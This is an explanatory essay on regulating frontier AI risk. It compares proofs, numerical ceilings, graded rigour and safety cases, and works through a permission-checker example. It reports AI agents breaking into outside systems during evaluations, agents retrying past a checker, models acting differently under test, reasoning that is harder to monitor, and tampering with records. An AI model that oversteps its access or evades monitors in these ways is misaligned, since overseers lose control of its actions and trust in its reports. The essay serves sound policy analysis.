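Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the true chance of harm will never again exceed the bound. They do not show how many observations are enough. They also derive bounds for data that are not independent, but these hold only with some probability, and raising that probability generally loosens the bound.

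The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start, with a probability above zero. If it is missing, probability will shift to whichever theories fit the observations best overall. Such a theory could predict ordinary days almost perfectly and be badly wrong about a rare disaster, as a model of Fukushima that left out large tsunamis would have been.

A guardrail would also need enough computing power to approximate the probabilities of a vast number of theories, and data about what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They also discuss the danger that an agent might tamper with the record to hide a harm.

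Even a valid bound on the risk of each action would not directly limit the yearly risk. An AI system that takes a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, would cause about one harmful event a day. The bound for each action would have to be far lower, and would then depend on theories about extremely rare events, for which data are scarcest.

### What developers and the EU use now

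In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds using capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Koessler and colleagues found that the three companies with published frameworks at the time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all used capabilities. OpenAI called its levels "risk thresholds" but had not defined them by the likelihood and severity of harm.

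The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such an event. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks. OpenAI then has to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient.

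Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now relies heavily on risk reports, which explain its reasoning about the dangers of its models. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. An aviation authority would ask for a number, or at least for the engineering reasons why the event should never happen in the life of the fleet.

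The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires them to define measurable tiers for each severe risk, based mainly on capability, though the tiers may also include risk estimates. Developers must leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments and must not proceed if the remaining risk is unacceptable. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words such as "unlikely".

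The Code therefore asks developers to consider probability without setting a numerical ceiling. It also asks them to estimate when they will reach the next tier and lets them use forecasts and surveys to do so. If experts keep underestimating progress, developers who rely on those forecasts will have less time to prepare their safeguards than they expect.

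## Which arrangement an AI regulator or safety case could adopt

The main laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to write a plan for managing severe risks and to follow it. The developer usually decides whether the plan is good enough. None of these laws requires a formal proof or sets a maximum probability of harm.

### What the law requires so far

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act sets no failure rate, and developers who follow the Code of Practice define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

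California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws, which DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) compares. Each requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois the maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, less than 0.6% of yearly revenue for any company big enough to count as a large developer.

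Illinois is the only one of the three that requires audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any important deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

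The audits check companies against their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. Suppose a developer promises to test each model on 40 hacking puzzles and to add safeguards if it solves more than 30. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the puzzles and counted correctly, but does not have to decide whether 30 was a sensible limit. The law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't help much, because it puts numbers on the harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

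The state may also see less than the auditor, because developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details before submitting the report. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to demand the full version.

California has started with the auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces an act, signed in September 2026, that gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a completed audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. An earlier version would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed act has no such commission, so California will approve auditors without having defined what a safe model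 is.

A companion act, AB 1405, requires people who offer AI audits to register with the state, according to the law-firm alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

There is no comparable federal law. In September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, as the Associated Press and others reported. Earlier that month, writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do.

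### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes beyond these laws by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, long before any public release. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

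*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, describes how the process should work. The training team presents an argument that its run is safe, which covers the model's training, the isolation of its environment and the monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

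By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and that confining a model to an isolated environment (sandboxing) is not enough by itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the September guidelines would be enough, but thinks full implementation would put developers "miles ahead" of where they are. That seems fair. The automatic pause and the written dissent constrain a team in a hurry, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and no outside authority can refuse permission.

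### Four arrangements compared

Older industries have tried four arrangements that an AI regulator could adopt. The regulator could require proofs, set a numerical limit on the probability of failure, scale the required rigour to the severity of a potential failure (as aviation does for software), or demand a safety case that combines several kinds of evidence.

| Arrangement | Evidence needed | Skill the assessor needs | Main cost | How a company could game it | A known failure |
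|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory proof | Exact specification and a checked proof | Formal methods, and enough knowledge of the application to judge the specification | Specialists, mostly at the start | Prove something easy | Britain dropped its general mandate for military software |
| Numerical ceiling | Failure data, or a defensible estimate for each route to harm | Statistics and hazard analysis | Enormous test programmes for rare harms | Choose favourable inputs | Boeing's 787 battery estimate |
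| Graded rigour | Records of reviews, tests and controls | Auditing and software engineering | Extra work on every release | Tick the boxes | ROCA, in products certified at EAL5+ |
| Safety case | An argument that connects all the evidence | All of the above, and the confidence to say no | Long expert reviews | Write towards the conclusion | The Nimrod aircraft |

Proof is the only one of these arrangements that covers inputs nobody has tested, including those an attacker would choose. A proof about the software around a model also remains valid when the developer replaces the model, and AI systems are making such proofs less work to produce. But a regulator would have to say what companies must prove, because many would pick whatever was easiest if left to decide. Nobody could comply with a demand to prove that the whole assistant is harmless, because nobody can write a specification of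 harmlessness. A narrower rule looks feasible, such as requiring companies to prove the correctness of any program that decides whether an AI agent may delete a hospital's backups.

A numerical ceiling would require someone to state how much harm is acceptable, which developers now mostly avoid doing. If it were set per year rather than per conversation, it would also catch the minor risks that Bloomfield and Rushby warn "may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale".

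The ceiling is hard to enforce when honest estimates of the same harm can differ a hundredfold, because a careful developer and a careless one can both submit a number below it and the regulator cannot tell them apart. Setting the ceiling would also be a political choice. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people tolerate deaths from cars more readily than deaths from aircraft, and mention a judgment that being killed by a self-driving car is 100 times less tolerable than being killed in an accident caused by a human driver. Ceilings therefore work best for failures that testers can recognise and count, such as an assistant revealing a customer's card number.

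Developers already practise a form of graded rigour. OpenAI applies its strictest security controls to its Astra models and to other cyber-related work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An auditor doesn't need to estimate the chance of a disaster to check whether they did so. However, OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and many Astra projects were still paused in August while engineers moved them to more secure systems.

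Aviation's record is a good argument for this approach, but aviation authorities had decades of incidents to learn from when they wrote their lists. An AI list written now would mostly contain what companies already do. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, give very low confidence in a learned model. A developer could therefore complete every item on the list and still have little idea whether its model was safe.

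The grades also need something to be based on. In aviation, the grade depends on what a failure would do to a particular aircraft, and the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software alone. AI companies, by contrast, grade the model itself. In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby urge regulators to concentrate on the deployed system instead. A model that drafts letters needs less protection than the same model connected to a power station. This approach would not cover every case, because the Hugging Face attack happened before there was any customer application to regulate.

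### The case for safety cases, and against them

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) says that companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves and that governments could require them. A safety case lets the developer choose the evidence, which suits a technology whose methods change every few months. But the developer has to explain why the evidence is enough. In the hacking puzzle example, it would have to justify the limit of 30.

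Britain's AISI helped to develop early versions of AI safety cases. In a 2024 template, the developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot do much damage even if it tries. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and a developer can hardly make it for a model that can break into companies. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by researchers from AISI and elsewhere, takes a different approach for an AI agent that might steal data. A red team makes the agent try, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop it. The developer then has to argue that the red team tried hard enough and that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use.

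The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft about two years earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for over 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the independent adviser, QinetiQ, still approved the work.

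The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, because they will look for evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, largely agree, and call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance.

Their remedy is a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. Each claim has to follow logically from the claims below it, so that any gap in the reasoning is visible. Reviewers record doubts as "defeaters", and the writers of the safety case must refute each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The writers also have to separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. For example, they have to justify the step from "We ran 3,000 trials and saw no harm" to "the assistant will rarely cause harm at work".

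Bloomfield and Rushby accept a finished argument only if reviewers cannot conceive of new information that would change their minds. This test is demanding, but it depends on the reviewers' imagination. Reviewers who had never considered a 14-metre wave could have approved the safety argument for Fukushima in good faith.

Other assurance specialists are dissatisfied with what AI developers have produced. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) rethink frontier AI safety cases based on practice in older industries. Their case study covers deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to conceal different aims, and help with weapons of mass destruction.

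Nimrod is strong evidence against letting a company write its own safety case for a weak reviewer. It is weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because the documents showed the hazards that BAE had left open, and a competent assessor with the power to refuse the safety case could have sent it back. A regulator could also require minimum controls whatever the safety case argues, much as the NRC requires defence in depth however low the calculated risk. A safety case combined with such controls looks better than any of the four arrangements used alone.

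### A permission checker

For example, an office assistant might read email, move files and make payments. A small program, the permission checker, must approve each action first. The assistant proposes a million actions a year. Testers have run 3,000 realistic trials of one action each and seen no harmful proposal, so by the zero-failure formula they are 95% confident that fewer than one proposal in 1,000 is harmful. Engineers have proved that the checker applies its rules exactly. Reviewers judge that the rules miss 1% of harmful actions.

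```
10⁶ proposals × 10⁻³ harmful × 0.01 missed  =  10 harmful actions a year
```

The actual number may be far lower, since the trials give only an upper limit. It may also be higher, because the 1% is a judgment, which the 95% confidence doesn't cover.

The proof justifies the assumption that the checker blocks everything its rules forbid, but it does not reduce the ten. If an unproved checker had a bug that let through a further 0.5% of harmful actions, the limit would be 15. Once the engineers have ruled out such bugs, a more elaborate proof of the same property adds nothing, because the remaining errors are in the rules.

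| Change to the example | Harmful actions a year, at most |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 |
| Testers run only 300 clean trials | 100 |
| Testers run 30,000 clean trials | 1 |
| Testers see one harmful proposal in 3,000 trials | 16 |
| Testers recognise only half of the harmful proposals | 20 |
| The rules miss 10% of harmful actions | 100 |
| The rules miss 0.1% of harmful actions | 1 |
| The assistant proposes a billion actions a year | 10,000 |

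To lower the limit to one harmful action in 100 years by testing alone, testers would need three million clean trials of each new model.

The reviewers could test their 1% figure by writing 300 harmful actions and running the checker on them. If it blocked all 300, they would have 95% confidence in that figure and at least 90% confidence that both figures hold. But this works only if the assistant's harmful proposals resemble the ones the reviewers wrote.

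The proof is more useful for limiting severity, which the count doesn't measure. Suppose the rules forbid any payment above $1,000. The proof shows that no action can break this rule, however the assistant arrived at the action. If all ten harmful actions were payments, the company would lose at most $10,000 a year. Nobody needs to estimate how often the assistant will try to send a million dollars, just as the steel enclosure around Boeing's battery works without a reliable estimate of how often the battery will burn.

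Stricter rules also have a drawback. If the checker wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, staff will be interrupted about 10,000 times a year. They may start approving requests without reading them, and the approval step would then no longer protect anyone.

### When the failures are connected

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the rules miss 1% of the harmful actions that this assistant will propose. That is doubtful. Developers train assistants to avoid obvious harm, so the harmful proposals that remain may be the subtle ones that the rules' authors also overlooked. Suppose one in ten is of a kind that no rule mentions:

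```
share missed:   (0.10 × 1) + (0.90 × 0.01)   =  0.109
limit:          10⁶ × 10⁻³ × 0.109           =  109 harmful actions a year
```

An agent may also try again after the checker stops it. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. Testing single actions would not reveal these retries. A rule that suspends the agent after a few refusals would limit them.

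The trials may also be connected. If the 3,000 actions came from 30 long sessions of 100 actions each, the testers might have only 30 independent results, and could then claim only that fewer than 9.5% of sessions go wrong. A year's work is 10,000 sessions, so up to 950 could go wrong. If the assistant made ten harmful attempts in each of these, it would succeed in about 91 of those sessions.

Sometimes the protection is not working. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models it was testing on cybersecurity tasks had broken into three companies' systems, and it reported a fourth case in September. The Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations in the July disclosure had been misconfigured. A calculation that treated the test boundary as another independent safeguard would have missed this,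 because one wrong setting can expose real systems in run after run.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a similar mistake disconnects the permission checker for a whole year. Nothing would then stop the harmful proposals, of which there could be up to 1,000:

```
(0.98 × 10) + (0.02 × 1,000)  =  about 30 harmful actions a year
```

Two-thirds of this total comes from the wrong setting. Making the rules ten times better would reduce the total only to 21, and the proof would not help, because it applies to a program that is no longer connected.

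The aviation rules on hidden failures suggest a much easier fix. Every day, the operator could send the checker a harmless action that it ought to refuse. If the checker approved the action or never received it, the operator would shut the assistant down. The mistake would then last a day instead of a year, and the limit would return to about ten.

### What a regulator could require now

A regulator could start with the software around AI agents that handle money, private data or important infrastructure. Bloomfield and Rushby want governments to require or encourage external monitoring, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk uses. In the office example, this would mean a checker the assistant cannot bypass, records it cannot alter, fixed limits on payments and deletions, and the daily test. Engineers know how to build all of these, and an assessor can inspect them.

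Proof could be optional here, as it is under DO-333. A developer that proved its checker correct could skip some otherwise required tests. A regulator might later require proof for a few small programs whose failure would be disastrous, once it had seen what the optional proofs cost.

Developers could also report the number of trials in each test, the number of failures, the test conditions and how they differ from real use. A regulator learns much more from "No harmful actions in 3,000 trials" than from "the risk is very low". The regulator could then set a limit on failures that testers can count.

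Incident reports would slowly build the kind of records that made probability estimates possible for pumps and valves. The engrossed Illinois bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but it mostly limits that term to events involving injury, death or catastrophe. If a model broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify, so the law could leave out many of the near misses that the aviation industry learned from.

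A regulator could require safety cases for training as well as for release, since OpenAI already has a process for writing them. The important additions would be giving the regulator unredacted copies and the power to refuse approval. Neither Illinois nor California has given a state body that power, so granting it would take new legislation.

Liability could give companies a further reason to be honest in these documents. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose rules on safety documentation and accountability that draw on nuclear power, aviation software and other fields. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews one developer's policy blueprint, says that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to the other obligations. The blueprint states such liability only as a principle, and someone would still have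 to turn it into a workable legal standard.

### What still needs research

Engineers can write exact rules for payments and deletions, but the checker for a legal memo or medical advice would probably have to be an AI system too. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such a checker must differ from the system it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable. There is no accepted way to demonstrate that it is more reliable.

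Nobody knows how to measure what a set of rules misses in open-ended work either. The 1% in the example was a judgment, and changing it to 10% affected the result as much as discarding nine-tenths of the trials. Researchers also need ways to tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Monitoring has a related problem, because many monitors read the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. A safety case that relies on readable reasoning could therefore weaken with the next model, and a regulator would have to make the developer recheck it for each new model.

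A numerical limit on rare catastrophes is further away than any of these arrangements, because it would require a defensible estimate of how often a model contributes to an event that has never happened.

### Who would assess the evidence

Under the Illinois and California acts, private firms carry out the assessments, and developers can pay them. The rules on conflicts of interest are sensible, but in Illinois the developer still chooses its auditor, and an auditor known for harsh reports may struggle to find clients. The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing the same blueprint, notes that a private industry of assessors would have to start from nothing. It says that with only about five frontier developers, a government body could be faster and more independent.

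The workload seems manageable. Suppose five developers each submit four safety cases a year, and each case occupies six specialists for six weeks. That is 720 person-weeks a year, or about 16 full-time specialists. Reviews of training runs could double or triple that number, but it would still be small for a national regulator. Hiring the specialists would be harder, because they can usually earn far more at the companies they would assess.

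AISI already has staff who test frontier models, although it is not a regulator. The European Commission has enforcement powers and can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Such a body could write useful technical standards, as RTCA does for aircraft software. But the FAA decides whether an aircraft may fly, and the three companies should not make the equivalent decision about their own models.

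A recent resignation at OpenAI shows why outside assessors matter. David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, resigned in October 2026 and blamed its culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with backup systems that catch human mistakes.

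OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that colleagues have become afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. Mediafax reports that OpenAI accuses the three of sharing sensitive information, including with an external review group, without following the proper procedures. They say they acted within the working norms of the time.

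That dispute is hard for outsiders to judge. But the person who writes a dissent report at OpenAI is an employee too, and may reasonably wonder which disagreements are safe to put in writing. A regulator could reduce the problem by receiving the dissent report directly and giving its author legal protection. It could also publish clear rules on what employees may show to outside reviewers.
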